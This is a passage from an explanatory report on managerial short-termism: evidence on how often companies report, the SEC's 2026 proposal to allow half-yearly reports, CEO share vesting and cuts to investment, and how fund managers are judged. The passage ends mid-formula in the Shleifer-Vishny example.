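After the change, investment in fixed assets such as factories and machinery fell by about 1.5 to 1.9 percent of total assets, so a company with $100 million of assets would invest $1.5 million to $1.9 million less a year. The drop lasted at least five years. It equals 15 to 21 percent of the standard deviation of investment in the sample, so it is sizeable but well within the ordinary differences between companies.

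As investment fell, sales per dollar of assets, the return on assets and sales growth also declined. If investment had fallen because frequent reports stopped managers from wasting money, companies should have been able to produce as much as before with fewer assets. The fall in investment came mainly from industries in which new plant and equipment takes longer to raise earnings. Kraft and colleagues found no similar fall in inventories, cash, marketable securities or money owed by customers, all of which tend to pay off sooner. They conclude that short-termism explains a significant part of the fall, so less waste may explain some of the rest. They could not check whether the fall was larger where managers had more reason to care about the share price, because the data for those years do not exist.

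The effect on fixed assets is surprising, since buying a machine takes little from this quarter's profit and Terry found no clear gap in such spending around the forecast. Kraft and colleagues' explanation is that a new plant or a new market may take several quarters to win customers, and investors may read the weak results in the meantime as a sign of bad judgement. Gigler and colleagues model the same mechanism, which does not require a manager to be trying to add a last cent of profit. Kraft and colleagues also wanted to study research spending, but the data were not good enough. Renhui Fu and colleagues (2020) partly filled this gap. Using the same historical setting, they found that companies that reported more often produced less innovation.

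### British companies after 2007

The more recent British evidence covers both the start and the end of a reporting rule. From 2007, companies had to publish an "interim management statement" in each half of the financial year, on top of their half-yearly and annual reports. In November 2014, Britain's Financial Conduct Authority dropped the requirement in order to reduce the pressure for short-term decisions.

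*Consequences of More Frequent Reporting* (Nallareddy, Pozen and Rajgopal, 2019) compares companies that the rule forced to start reporting quarterly with those that already did so by choice. If frequent reports discourage investment, the companies that had to start should have fallen behind the others after 2007. They did not fall behind in capital spending, the stock of plant and equipment, research and development, or intangible assets. The main comparison covers 2005 to 2010, and the financial crisis began just as the rule took effect, so the researchers repeated the tests without 2008 to 2010 and with 2011 to 2013, with the same result. Ending the requirement also had virtually no effect on investment.

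However, the statements gave investors few numbers to react to. The rule required only an explanation of important events and a general description of the company's finances. An earlier draft of the British study, which Kraft and colleagues cite, found that 94 percent of the companies that had to start reporting published statements without quarterly sales and earnings. Quarterly reports with both figures became rarer under the rule. In 2005, 16 percent of all companies in the sample issued them, compared with 8 percent in 2010. Among companies that had been reporting by choice, the share fell from 52 to 19 percent. Nallareddy and colleagues suggest that these companies saw the regulator accept reports without figures and decided they could publish less too.

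Over the same five years, the share of companies that forecast their own annual sales or earnings rose from 28 to 50 percent. Part of the increase came from companies that began giving a forecast at the start of the year and confirming or revising it in each quarterly statement. The British rule may therefore have given some managers a new annual target to meet, but no quarterly one.

### Why the two results differ

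The difference is most likely due to the profit figure. According to the SEC's *Semiannual Reporting* (2026), the half-yearly form that American companies used from 1955 to 1970 covered only sales, tax, profit and a few related items, with no detailed balance sheet. But it showed investors the profit, and in the theory an early profit figure makes a good slow project look like a mistake. A British statement that described trading in general terms could not have that effect. Nallareddy and colleagues did find no effect even among companies that published figures, but this is weaker evidence than it seems, because so few of the companies that had to start reporting published any.

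The two studies also looked at different changes in reporting frequency. Some of the American companies went from one report a year to two, while the British ones went from two to four. The first change could have an effect even if the second did not.

The effect of half a century of change in the stock market is harder to judge. Nallareddy and colleagues list several reasons why American evidence from before 1970 may be out of date, among them shorter terms for chief executives, activist hedge funds and investors who hold a share for less than a year on average. Most of these changes should make managers more sensitive to early results. But investors now have other ways to follow a company between reports. Some buy satellite images of retailers, for example, so they lose less information when an official report is missing than they would have in 1960.

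The end of the British rule is also a weak test because only 45 companies, or 9 percent of the sample, had switched to half-yearly reporting by October 2016, nearly two years after the change. A study of so few companies can easily miss a modest effect. Those that switched were also more likely to lose analysts who followed their shares. Similarly, Tobias Bornemann and colleagues found that few companies stopped quarterly reporting entirely after Austria ended its rule requiring it, though most left out the detailed notes.

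These companies may have kept reporting quarterly because it did them no harm, or because they could not stop. Kraft and colleagues point to a model in which managers would like to promise to disclose less, so that they can invest for the longer term, but cannot make the promise believable, so they disclose more and invest less. If that is right, lifting a requirement will do little for the companies it was supposed to help.

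Evidence from other studies is mixed. Jürgen Ernstberger and colleagues (2017) found that European companies required to report quarterly did more "real earnings management", such as producing more than they needed or cutting discretionary spending to improve reported profit. Nallareddy and colleagues doubt the measurements, because the estimated manipulation is more than one and a half times the size of the earnings and the database fills in missing quarterly figures by splitting half-yearly ones. In Singapore, where the duty to report quarterly depended on a company's size, Peter Kajüter and colleagues (2019) compared companies on either side of the threshold. They found that the duty lowered the value of smaller companies, but found no sign that it made managers invest more short-sightedly. The cost of preparing the reports might alone explain the loss.

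A laboratory experiment published in *Management Science* found that frequent reports caused only modest short-termism and did not correct overinvestment. Laboratory experiments avoid the differences between countries and decades, but the stakes are much smaller than in a company. The evidence that frequent profit figures can reduce long-term investment comes mainly from one period of American history. It is good evidence for that period, but a poor basis for predicting what would happen if American companies moved from four reports a year to two.

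### The American proposal of May 2026

On 5 May 2026, the SEC proposed letting American listed companies file one half-yearly report, Form 10-S, instead of three quarterly ones. They would still file an annual report, and would choose each year between quarterly and half-yearly reporting. Form 10-S would contain the same kinds of information as a quarterly report, and an outside accountant would still have to review it. Companies would have 40 or 45 days after the end of the half-year to file it (XBRL US, 2026). The option would be open to nearly 6,000 companies.

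Half-yearly reporting would be a return to an old American practice. The European Union, Britain and Hong Kong require only half-yearly reports, and Japan changed its law in 2024 to do the same. The Long-Term Stock Exchange, an American exchange, petitioned the SEC in September 2025 to let companies report half-yearly, arguing that quarterly reports harm long-term value.

Many supporters of the change talk about short-termism, but the SEC makes only cautious claims about it. It says that less frequent scrutiny could weaken managers' incentive to focus on early results, and that managers could spend more time on strategy and less on preparing reports. But it concedes that the change is unlikely to affect investments meant to pay off in five or ten years, and that the design of executives' pay or the forecasts companies give to investors may matter more. It calls the evidence on companies'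 real decisions "mixed", and cites Gigler and colleagues for the points that frequent reports may discipline managers and may also make them more short-termist.

Its main argument is that companies differ. A young biotechnology company may have no sales, and its share price may depend more on clinical trials than on quarterly accounts. Stein gave the same example of a company under less pressure from current profits. The CFA Institute, an association of investment professionals, reports that drug companies and the property industry have made similar arguments for flexibility. Rice Business' *10-Q Rarely Breaks Earnings News. So Why Keep It?* describes a comment letter from a group of academics who also favour letting companies choose, provided that the rules against giving some investors information before others stay in place.

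The option might change less than its name suggests, because many companies announce their quarterly earnings in a press release before they file the official report. In the SEC's data for 2024, larger companies issued such a release with about 92 percent of their filings and smaller ones with about 56 percent. The law does not require these releases. A company could drop the official quarterly report and keep the announcement, and analysts would still forecast quarterly earnings for it to meet. The SEC expects some companies to do this and calls them "hybrid reporters."

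### What supporters and critics count

The SEC estimates that a quarterly report costs the average company $110,000 in staff time and outside fees, or $330,000 a year for three. Replacing them with one half-yearly report, at $132,000, would save the company $198,000 a year and give its managers more time for other work.

MFA (2026), a trade association for hedge funds and other investment firms, summarises the main economic conclusion of the SEC's proposal as total benefits of about $394 million a year against costs of about $159 million, a difference worth roughly $1.7 billion to $2.0 billion over ten years. The yearly totals almost exactly equal the SEC's figures per company multiplied by 1,195, the number of half-yearly reports the SEC assumes in its paperwork estimates. The benefit therefore appears to be what companies would save by no longer filing quarterly reports, and the cost appears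 to be almost entirely that of the half-yearly reports replacing them. Neither figure seems to include the value of better investment decisions or the losses to investors from waiting longer for information. The SEC also says it cannot predict how many companies would switch.

When the Nasdaq stock exchange surveyed some of its listed companies in 2019, they estimated that quarterly reporting cost them an average of about $335,000 a quarter. The median was only $75,000, because a few companies reported very large costs. Of the 183 companies that answered a question about half-yearly reports, three-quarters thought such reports would benefit them or their investors.

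CCMR (2026), a research group on financial regulation, recommends keeping quarterly reports and expects that most companies would save little in compliance costs by dropping them. Many loan contracts require quarterly figures, so some borrowers would still have to prepare them. Banks that handle a sale of new shares or bonds may also require a recent review by the company's accountant. CCMR adds that short-termism, to the extent it exists, probably comes from several market forces that less frequent reporting may not affect.

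The critics' larger objection is that investors would have less information. *SEC's quarterly reporting retreat meets an investor revolt* (Almazora, 2026) reports that the Investment Adviser Association, the CFP Board and the CFA Institute warned that the change would widen information gaps and raise costs for advisers and their clients. CII, which represents large investors such as pension funds, argued that fewer data points would make it harder to spot a trend in a company's results in time. Some research supports these worries. Robert Stoumbos (2023) found that the gap between better- and worse-informed investors grows steadily after each earnings announcement until the next one closes it. Renhui Fu and colleagues (2012) found, in American data from 1951 to 1973, that the cost of capital fell by more than 0.6 percentage points for companies that began reporting more often.

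A difference of that size matters for long-term projects. The slow project in the first section, which pays 210 after five years, is worth about 130 today at a discount rate of 10 percent and about 134 at 9.4 percent. If reporting less often raises the return investors demand, it makes slow projects less attractive, even though it also spares managers from being judged early. Kraft and colleagues knew of this effect and still found that investment fell when companies reported more often, so the pressure on managers seems to have outweighed it in the period they studied.

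Comparisons with Britain also understate what American investors might lose. The Shadow SEC (2026), a group that comments on the regulator's work, points out that American companies must report only certain events as they happen, and otherwise answer a fixed set of questions in their periodic reports. British companies have a continuing duty to disclose important events, so their investors learn more between reports. The group would prefer to keep quarterly reports compulsory, but calls making them optional "the lesser of two evils" compared with abolishing them.

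### The response to the proposal

According to MLex's *US SEC plan to cut company filings met with flood of protests*, a tracker run by Tzachi Zach, an accounting professor at Ohio State University, had counted more than 170,000 original letters in the public comments by 8 August 2026, and 99.5 percent opposed the change. Keep It Quarterly, a campaign against the proposal, claims in *200,000 Said No. The SEC Chairman Calls It a 'Misunderstanding.'* (2026) that the SEC received more than 200,000 comments, the most in its history, and complains that the chairman attributed them to a misunderstanding.

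The people who wrote the letters felt strongly, but they are not a random sample of shareholders, and the campaign was urging its supporters to write. Opposition from investors also doesn't prove that quarterly reports serve them well. In a model by Hermalin and Weisbach (2012), which Kraft and colleagues summarise, investors lobby for more disclosure even where less would leave them better off. Each investor wants to know more about a company whose manager has already made the decisions, but managers make worse decisions when they expect to be watched. This is only a theoretical possibility, and many investors may be right that they need the information.

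The argument continued in November, with no sign of a final rule by the 24th. On 5 November, NJTODAY.NEWS's *Investor group says audit board plan would help SEC end quarterly reports* (2026) reported a complaint from the campaign group Better Markets about a planned change to the rules for auditors. On 24 November, Knowledge at Wharton's *How Would Semi-Annual Reporting Affect Firms, Investors, and Capital Formation?* (2026) still described the SEC's plan as a proposal, and reported that a group of Wharton professors thought the proposal overstated the benefits and understated the harm.

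### Frequent reports and early rewards

How often people learn about an agent's results is separate from how long they wait before rewarding or punishing the agent for them, though people debating quarterly reports often confuse the two. For example, a manager who reports every quarter may be unable to sell any shares for five years, and one who publishes accounts once a year may receive a bonus that depends on each month's sales.

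In the simplified version of Stein's model, a manager inflates earnings by b = a·m / ((1 − a)·k). A reporting rule can change m, the response of the share price to earnings, while a pay contract can change a, the manager's weight on that price. With the earlier values of 0.2 for a, 2 for m and 0.5 for k, the manager inflates earnings by 1. Halving the price response reduces this to 0.5, and halving the manager's weight on the price instead reduces it to about 0.44. If the weight is zero, the manager has no reason to inflate earnings, however often the company reports. But in practice a board can't easily reduce the weight to zero, since a manager who owns no shares may still fear dismissal or a takeover when the price falls.

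Publishing results less often also doesn't change the pressure inside a company. The board and senior managers still see internal accounts, and Graham and colleagues heard that bonuses often depend on internal targets. The SEC notes that some executives' contracts use quarterly measures of performance, and that companies would have to renegotiate these contracts if they switched to less frequent reports. If a company stopped publishing quarterly profits but still based its managers' pay on them, the managers would have much the same reason to put off a project that was slow to make money.

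A principal can also collect results often but reward them late. A board that decides on a reward after five years will judge better if it has the quarterly figures, because they help it distinguish a project that was always slow from one that went wrong in its second year.

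## Chief executives in the quarter their shares vest

In Stein's model, managers who expect to sell more shares soon will sacrifice more investment to raise today's share price. Testing this requires a measure of how much a manager cares about the price in a given quarter, and the dates on which executives' shares vest provide one.

American companies pay their chief executives partly in shares and options, which are rights to buy shares later at a set price. Until a grant vests, the executive cannot sell the shares or exercise the options, and most grants take three to five years to vest in full. A grant can vest all on one day, such as its third anniversary (cliff vesting), or in part each year (graded vesting). Some grants vest only if the company reaches a target, often for its share price.

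### Measuring concern for today's price

A chief executive's total holdings are a poor guide to how much the executive cares about the short-term share price, because shares the executive will keep for ten years are a reason to care about the long run. Actual sales can mislead too, because a chief executive who learns privately that the business is weakening may sell shares and cancel projects without either decision causing the other. Executives also sell to meet unexpected expenses, and an executive who had not planned to sell had no reason to push up the price beforehand.

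The number of shares vesting in a quarter largely avoids these problems. The board usually set that number several years earlier, when it granted the shares, so this quarter's business news has little influence on it. The executive also knows the vesting date in advance and can prepare for it.

Edmans and colleagues illustrate the calculation with James McCann, then chief executive of the American flower retailer 1-800-Flowers.com. In mid-2008 McCann had about $236 million in shares and options that had already vested. Over the next financial year, about $301,000 more vested between October and December, about $70,000 between April and June, and nothing in the other two quarters. These figures count an option as a fraction of a share, because its value usually rises by less than a dollar when the share price rises by a dollar.

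The example also raises a doubt about the measure. McCann could apparently have sold some of the $236 million at any time, so another $301,000 may not have changed anything. The average chief executive in the study had about $70 million of vested shares and options, and the median was $13 million. Edmans and colleagues reply that many executives are less free to sell than they seem. Boards often require them to own a minimum amount, and some executives hold shares to keep their votes or show confidence in the company. Newly vested shares count towards the minimum, which lets the executive sell others. Vesting also brings a tax bill, which some executives pay by selling shares.

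The sales data support this, but the link is weak. When the amount vesting rises by one standard deviation, or about $2.3 million, the chief executive sells about $140,000 more in shares in the same quarter. That is 16 percent of average sales, but only about six cents for each extra dollar that vests.

### Lower investment and better news

Since 2006, American companies have had to disclose each grant to their top executives separately. Edmans and colleagues used these disclosures to estimate how much vested in each quarter at about 2,000 companies between 2007 and 2010, leaving out utilities and financial firms. Nothing vested in 62 percent of the quarters. They then estimated

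ΔI = α + β·V + controls + ε,

where ΔI is the change in investment from the previous quarter as a share of the company's assets, and V is the value of the shares and options vesting. The controls include cash, debt, recent share returns and the rest of the chief executive's pay. They also include a constant for each company, so in effect the regression compares a company's heavy vesting quarters with its own light ones. If vesting leads managers to cut investment, β should be negative.

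The link between vesting and investment growth was negative for research spending, for two measures of capital spending, and for research spending combined with each of those measures. A one-standard-deviation rise in vesting went with a fall in investment growth equal to 0.2 percent of assets a year, which Edmans and colleagues put at 11 percent of the average investment ratio. For the median company, with assets of $856 million, that is about $1.8 million a year. The results were weaker for the level of investment than for its growth. Edmans and colleagues suggest this is because managers find it easier to slow hiring than to dismiss researchers or stop building a half-finished plant.

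The link between vesting and cuts in investment remained when the researchers counted only grants that vest with time. This excludes cases where the cuts caused the vesting by raising profits enough to meet a target.

A company announces a quarter's profit only after the quarter has ended, when a chief executive who wants to gain from a cut may already have sold shares. The good news therefore has to reach investors sooner. Analysts did raise their profit forecasts more during quarters with heavy vesting, and companies issued more upbeat guidance about their earnings, but not more negative guidance. Of the shares that chief executives sold in a quarter, about 67 percent were sold within 20 trading days of upbeat guidance, compared with the roughly 43 percent expected if sales had been spread evenly. Much of this clustering may reflect company rules, which often allow executives to trade only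 shortly after an earnings announcement, when most guidance comes out, but the executives still got the better price.

When more of a chief executive's shares vested, the company was more likely to beat the forecast by a cent or less. A one-standard-deviation rise in vesting increased the chance by 4 percentage points, from an average of 11 percent, but did not make larger beats more likely. A chief executive who beats the forecast by a wide margin could have released more good news earlier and sold at a higher price, but releasing too much risks a miss. Vesting may therefore explain some of the bunching that Terry found just above the forecast.

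The personal gain looks small. Share prices rose by an average of 2.5 percent relative to the market around upbeat guidance, and chief executives sold an average of $958,000 in shares over the next 20 trading days, so the guidance was worth about $24,000 to them. They also had an average of $5.7 million in unvested shares and options, so they would lose more than they gained if cutting investment lowered the company's long-run value by more than about 0.4 percent. Edmans and colleagues respond that people have traded illegally on inside information for similar amounts. This calculation also helps explain why the cuts are modest.

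### Short-termism, thrift or timing

Short-termism is only one explanation for the cuts. Managers might have been removing wasteful spending, or boards might have arranged for shares to vest when the company would have few good projects left. The data include how much each company invested but not how good the abandoned projects were, so Edmans and colleagues could only test these explanations indirectly.

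Deliberate timing by boards is the least convincing of the three explanations. A board would have to predict, years ahead, the quarter in which good projects would become scarce. Investment still fell when the researchers counted only grants made at least two years earlier, which should make such predictions harder. Analysts raised their profit forecasts during the quarter, which is also evidence against timing. If boards could foresee the drop in investment years ahead, analysts should have known about it by the start of the quarter and would have had no reason to raise their forecasts.

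Accidental timing is harder to rule out. Companies tend to make grants in the same month each year, so the shares also tend to vest in the same season. The regression removes seasonal swings that all companies share, but not those specific to one company. If a retailer always invests less in the spring and its grants happen to vest then, the regression would show a link between vesting and investment that nobody intended, even if it used only older grants.

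Edmans and colleagues tested whether managers were cutting waste by looking for other signs of thrift. In quarters with heavy vesting, production costs and operating expenses did not fall relative to sales, and sales did not grow faster. This is weak evidence against waste-cutting, since a manager could drop a few bad projects without making the rest of the business more efficient. The partial recovery of investment over the next three quarters is stronger evidence, though it did not appear on every measure. Managers have reason to restart good projects they postponed, but not worthless ones they cancelled. However, investment would also recover after a seasonal dip. And if the cuts are mostly delays, they cost shareholders less than cancellations would.

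The cuts were also concentrated at companies where large investors owned less of the stock. Edmans and colleagues argue that large investors study a company's long-run value, so a manager is less likely to impress them with one quarter's profit. But large investors may also prevent waste throughout the year, leaving less to trim when shares vest, so the pattern fits either short-termism or cutting waste. The cuts were larger under older chief executives on one broad measure of investment, but not on another. This suggests short-termism, because a bad decision has less time to hurt an older executive's career.

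Edmans and colleagues favour short-termism as the explanation for the investment cuts, but accept that the cuts may instead have removed wasteful spending. To rule this out, they would need to know how the cuts affected the company's value. That is hard to tell from later share returns, which depend on far more than one quarter's change in investment.

### Buybacks and takeovers

Later returns are more useful for judging buybacks than investment cuts. If a company spends $10 million buying back its own shares and they lag the market by 10 percent, the shareholders who stayed overpaid by about $1 million, whatever caused the lag. Takeovers are also easier to judge than investment cuts, because they have a clear announcement date and are often large enough to affect the buyer's share price for years.

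Edmans, Fang and Huang (2019), in *The Long-Term Consequences of Short-Term Incentives*, applied the vesting measure to buybacks and takeovers, using American data from 2006 to 2016. A one-standard-deviation rise in vesting, about $2.6 million, raised the chance of a buyback in the same quarter by 1.2 percentage points, from an average of 37.5 percent. It raised the chance of announcing a takeover by 0.6 points, from an average of 15.8 percent. The link with buybacks hardly changed when they controlled for research and capital spending, so companies do not seem to have simply funded buybacks with the money they saved by investing less.

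The table gives the difference in yearly share returns, relative to the American stock market, that went with a one-standard-deviation rise in vesting.

| Period | Buybacks | Takeovers |
|---|---|---|
| The two quarters around the event | 0.61 points higher | 1.47 points higher |
| First year afterwards | 1.11 points lower | 0.79 points lower |
| Second year | 0.75 points lower | 0.37 points lower (could be chance) |
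| Third year | No clear difference | 0.73 points lower |
| Fourth year | No clear difference | 0.62 points lower |

The first row covers only half a year, so the actual early gain around a buyback was about 0.3 points. Shareholders who kept their shares lost almost 1.9 points over the next two years. The published version, by Edmans, Fang and Huang (2022), reports lower returns for two to three years after buybacks.

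If the chief executives had been buying cheap shares or good companies, the later returns should have been higher. The lower returns also suggest that investors were fooled, unlike those in Stein's model. Edmans, Fang and Huang suggest that investors often fail to allow for vesting because the schedules are hard to reconstruct from company filings. But as mentioned earlier, share prices respond less to earnings in years of heavy vesting, which suggests that investors sometimes allow for it. Investors may be better at discounting a familiar figure such as quarterly profit than at judging a takeover.

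Later accounting losses suggest that companies overpaid for takeovers. When a company pays more for another business than its identifiable assets are worth, it records the difference as goodwill and must write this down if the business turns out to be worth less. The average write-down over four years was 16.8 percent of the price paid, and a one-standard-deviation rise in vesting at the time of the deal added 0.9 percentage points.

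Edmans, Fang and Huang give an example of a takeover that briefly raised the buyer's share price. In June 2012 Bazaarvoice, an American software company, bought PowerReviews, its closest competitor, and Bazaarvoice's shares rose above $20. Its officers and directors sold $90 million of stock before the US Department of Justice brought an antitrust case in January 2013. Bazaarvoice had to sell PowerReviews, and its own shares fell below $7. Internal messages had described removing its main competitor as a motive for the deal, so the researchers think the executives probably expected legal trouble. The example shows how insiders could benefit from such a takeover, but not how common such takeovers are.

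*Equity-based compensation and the timing of share repurchases* (Dittmann, Li and colleagues, 2025) is the most serious challenge to the buyback results. Companies restrict trading by insiders at certain times, and they schedule both buybacks and share pay around these restrictions and their earnings announcements. Dittmann and colleagues found that this calendar fully explains why buybacks and share pay coincide. Companies are less likely to buy back stock when their chief executives sell shares.

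This weakens another finding by Edmans, Fang and Huang, that chief executives sold about twice as much stock in the two days after a buyback announcement as in the two days before. A trading restriction that ended at the same time could produce that pattern. But the calendar does not obviously explain why shares did worse after buybacks in heavy vesting quarters than after other buybacks, and it has no direct bearing on takeovers.

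The lower returns could have another explanation. The measure values vesting shares at the current price, so it tends to be higher when the share price is high, and unusually high prices may be followed by poor returns anyway. The pattern was similar when the researchers compared each company with companies that had similar characteristics, which makes that explanation less likely but doesn't rule it out. The lower returns are still the best evidence that executives with vesting shares sometimes act against the interests of shareholders who keep their shares.

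### An accounting rule that made options vest early

In December 2004, American accounting authorities adopted FAS 123-R, a rule that required companies to subtract the cost of stock options from their profits. It also covered unvested options that companies had granted years earlier. A company could avoid most of the expense of these older options by making them vest before the rule applied to it. In *Managerial Short-Termism and Investment* (2020), Ladika and Sautner studied 723 companies that did so. At these companies, chief executives' incentives from unvested shares and options fell by 78 percent.

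The companies had chosen to speed up vesting, so comparing them with companies that did not could mislead. For example, companies that rely heavily on options may invest more or less than others. The rule's starting date allows a fairer comparison, because the rule applied from a company's first financial year beginning after 15 June 2005. A company whose year began on 1 July had to comply in July 2005, while one whose year began on 1 June had until June 2006. Most companies had settled their financial years long before, for reasons unrelated to their investment prospects in 2005. Companies with the earlier deadline were more likely to speed up vesting in 2005, and those with the later deadline in 2006. Ladika and Sautner checked whether each group also cut investment in the year when it was more likely to speed up vesting.

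Companies that sped up vesting cut both research and capital spending, by a combined $14 million at the median company. The cuts were larger where the chief executive's incentives had become more short-term. Soon afterwards, these companies reported higher earnings and beat analysts' forecasts more often, and their share prices rose temporarily. Over the next year their chief executives exercised 65 percent more options and sold most of the resulting shares.

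As a check, an early draft of Ladika and Sautner (2014) also repeated the comparison for years before the rule and found no difference in investment between companies with early and late deadlines. An ordinary seasonal pattern is therefore an unlikely explanation, which addresses a weakness in the work by Edmans and colleagues. The study supports the claim that earlier vesting causes managers to invest less, at least at companies willing to change their vesting dates to improve reported profit. Other companies may respond differently.

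The event also let chief executives take more of their options with them if they left. *The Retention Effects of Unvested Equity* (Jochem, Ladika and Sautner, 2018) found that the share leaving voluntarily rose from 5 to 21 percent as a result. Some of the investment cuts may therefore have come from chief executives who expected to leave and cared less about what happened afterwards. They would still have been acting on a short horizon, but only partly because they wanted a high share price.

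It is again less clear whether shareholders lost. In the 2014 draft, the cuts occurred only in industries with little competition. Ladika and Sautner argue that strong competition punishes managers who neglect investment, but weak competition also allows waste to survive, so these companies may have had more waste to cut. The draft also found that companies that sped up vesting lagged the stock market by about 14 percent over two years, after adjusting for risk. This suggests that shareholders lost, though the departure of many chief executives could explain part of the lag.

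### How large the effects are

The estimate of 11 percent of average investment probably overstates the fall in an ordinary heavy vesting quarter. If 0.2 percent of assets equals 11 percent of average investment, that average is just under 2 percent of assets. This looks like a single quarter's spending, while the 0.2 percent is a yearly rate. In the data Edmans, Fang and Huang used, research and capital spending together averaged about 2.1 percent of assets per quarter, or more than 8 percent a year. Measured against a full year's spending, the fall would be closer to 2 or 3 percent. This correction is rough because the two papers use somewhat different companies and measures of investment.

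The extra spending on buybacks averages about $1.5 million a quarter, or $6.2 million a year. Edmans, Fang and Huang note that the yearly figure is more than the $1.8 million fall in investment, but the buyback figure is for a company of average size, worth $5 billion, and the investment figure is for a much smaller one. The extra buybacks equal 0.03 percent of the company's market value a quarter, compared with average buybacks of 0.36 percent.

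The $14 million cut that followed the accounting change was much larger, but the companies had removed most of the chief executive's unvested incentives at once. An ordinary vesting date releases only part of them.

Short-term pressure could be large overall even if the differences between quarters are small. Edmans and colleagues compare each company's heavy vesting quarters with its light ones, so they can detect only pressure that rises and falls with vesting. A chief executive who always fears dismissal or a takeover may invest too little in every quarter, and this comparison would not show it.

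## Fund managers judged on one to three years of returns

A chief executive has less to fear from a weak quarter if the company's shareholders are willing to wait. Many shareholders are institutions such as pension funds and mutual funds, which held about 60 percent of the median American listed company at the end of 2012, up from less than 10 percent in 1980, according to an estimate cited in *Mutual fund transparency and corporate myopia* (Agarwal, Vashishtha and Venkatachalam, 2017). But the people who pick shares for these institutions are agents too. They invest other people's money, and they can lose their clients or their jobs after a few poor years.

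An employee saving for retirement often pays into a pension plan. The organisation behind the plan (the plan sponsor) hires an investment firm, and one of the firm's fund managers invests the money in company shares. The employee may not need the money for thirty years, but the sponsor judges the firm, and the firm judges its fund manager, over much shorter periods. Savers can also invest without a pension plan by buying into a mutual fund, which pools many people's money.

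*Choosing Investment Managers* (Goyal, Wahal and Yavuz, 2023) describes how plan sponsors usually search for an investment firm. The sponsor, often with a consultant's help, invites proposals. Firms answer a questionnaire about their staff, fees and products, and a few finalists present to the sponsor's investment committee. Among other things, the committee considers how the firm's past returns compare with a benchmark, such as an index of large American companies. The investment writer Swedroe says the typical review cycle is three years.

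### What a fund manager's pay depends on

In 2005 the SEC began requiring mutual funds to explain how they pay their managers. If a bonus depends on returns, the fund must state the evaluation window, the period over which those returns are measured. Ma, Tang and Gómez (2019), in *Portfolio Manager Compensation in the U.S. Mutual Fund Industry*, collected these disclosures for more than 4,500 American funds from 2006 to 2011. At 79 percent of the funds, the manager's bonus explicitly depended on the fund's returns. The windows ranged from one quarter to ten years and averaged three years. Of the funds that disclosed the size of the bonus, about 70 percent offered a maximum at least as large as the salary.

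Most funds with such a bonus combine several windows, such as the last one, three and five years. The most recent year can then count for much more than the windows' average length of three years suggests. If a fund gives equal weight to the average yearly return over each window, the latest year makes up about 51 percent of the score, because it falls in all three windows, while the fifth year back makes up about 7 percent. A manager who stays for another five years eventually gets full credit for every year's return, but one who expects to leave by next year has reason to care mostly about this year's.

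Early drafts by Ma and colleagues suggested that judging managers over longer windows leads to better results. *Portfolio manager compensation and mutual fund performance*, a draft from May 2016, found that American share funds whose average window was 1.2 years longer earned about 0.28 percentage points more a year, after adjusting for the kinds of shares they held. The link was much weaker when the researchers added funds that had disclosed their window but not their benchmark. In the published article, Ma and colleagues report little evidence that any pay arrangement is linked to better later results.

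The earlier result was hard to interpret anyway. Reuter (2015) pointed out in *Discussion of "Portfolio Manager Compensation in the U.S. Mutual Fund Industry"* that only 39 of the 814 investment firms in one draft varied the form of pay among their own managers. Comparing long windows with short ones therefore mostly meant comparing different firms, and the firms with long windows may have been better in other ways. The published result doesn't prove that the length of the window is unimportant. Ma and colleagues suggest that each firm may already have chosen the arrangement that suits it, which would leave little difference to find.

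Managers' pay records suggest that bonus formulas matter less than the disclosures imply. *Are Mutual Fund Managers Paid for Investment Skill?* (Ibert, Kaniel and colleagues, 2017) studied the incomes of Swedish fund managers from 1994 to 2015. An extra percentage point of return above the benchmark was associated with only 0.39 percent more pay, or about $800 for a manager earning $210,000. Typical differences in the fee revenue from a manager's funds affected pay about ten times as much as typical differences in returns. *Fund Flows and Income Risk of Fund Managers* (Cen, Dou and colleagues, 2023) found a similar pattern in US Census data. Managers' pay depended mainly on how much money they managed, although returns also affected bonuses directly.

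The disclosures are compatible with this, although only about 20 percent of the funds told the SEC that the amount under management affects the bonus. About half linked the bonus to the investment firm's profits, and most firms charge clients a percentage of the money they manage. A manager's pay therefore depends heavily on whether clients stay, and clients look at past returns.

### How little three years of returns reveal

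Returns over a few years are a poor guide to skill because luck has a large effect on them. Analysts often measure skill by the information ratio, the manager's average yearly return above the benchmark divided by the standard deviation of that excess return. A manager who beats the benchmark by an average of 2 percentage points a year, with a standard deviation of 4 points, has an information ratio of 0.5.

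To judge whether a record is likely to be luck, one can calculate a test statistic:

t = information ratio × √(number of years).

Firstlinks, an Australian investment newsletter, explains the same relationship between a manager's information ratio, the length of the record and the t-statistic. Statisticians commonly treat a t-statistic of about 2 as reasonable evidence that a result is more than luck. For managers with an information ratio of 0.5, the statistic averages only 0.87 after three years and reaches 2 after sixteen. Even after sixteen years, about half of these managers would fall short of 2 because their luck had been worse than average. At an information ratio of 0.3, the statistic takes about 44 years to reach 2 on average.

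A skilled manager can also trail the benchmark by chance. If each year's excess return is independent of the others and normally distributed, a manager with an information ratio of 0.5 has a 31 percent chance of trailing over one year and a 19 percent chance over three. Suppose one manager in five is this good, and the rest only match the benchmark on average. After three years, 81 percent of the skilled managers will be ahead of the benchmark, but so will half of the others. Only about 29 percent of the managers who are ahead will be skilled, so a sponsor who picks one of them at random will probably choose someone who was lucky.

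Few fund managers stay long enough to settle the question. Kostovetsky and Warner (2015), whom Agarwal and colleagues cite, found that the median manager lasts 2.4 years.

A fund manager has a reason to prefer quick gains when some investments, like the slow project in the first section, take longer to pay off than the period over which the manager is judged. Luck makes the judgement unreliable but does not by itself create that reason.

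Fear of dismissal can also make a manager too cautious. Suppose clients leave if the manager trails the benchmark by more than 5 points over three years. The manager in the example, who gains 2 points in an average year, has about a 6 percent chance of losing them. The manager can cut that risk to about 1 percent by halving every bet and holding the benchmark's shares with the rest of the money, but this also halves the clients' average gain to 1 point a year.

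### When a sound investment drives clients away

A fund manager can be right about an investment and still lose clients before it pays off. In *The Limits of Arbitrage* (1997), Andrei Shleifer and Robert Vishny modelled managers who buy an asset they know is underpriced and wait for the price to recover. Their clients don't know what the asset is worth and can judge the managers only by past returns.

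Shleifer and Vishny give a numerical example, restated here in dollars. Suppose an asset is really worth $1 billion, and everyone will know this two periods from now. Other investors are too pessimistic, so the specialist fund managers put all $200 million of their clients' money into the asset. It trades at 90 cents per dollar of true value, so the managers will gain about 11 percent if they can hold it until everyone knows its value.

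The other investors then become even more pessimistic, and the price falls to about 76 cents. The managers' position has lost 15 percent, but anyone who buys now will gain about 31 percent. A person investing their own money would want to buy more. The managers' clients instead see a loss and take money out. In the model, the money under management changes according to

F₂ = F₁ × (1 + s × R),

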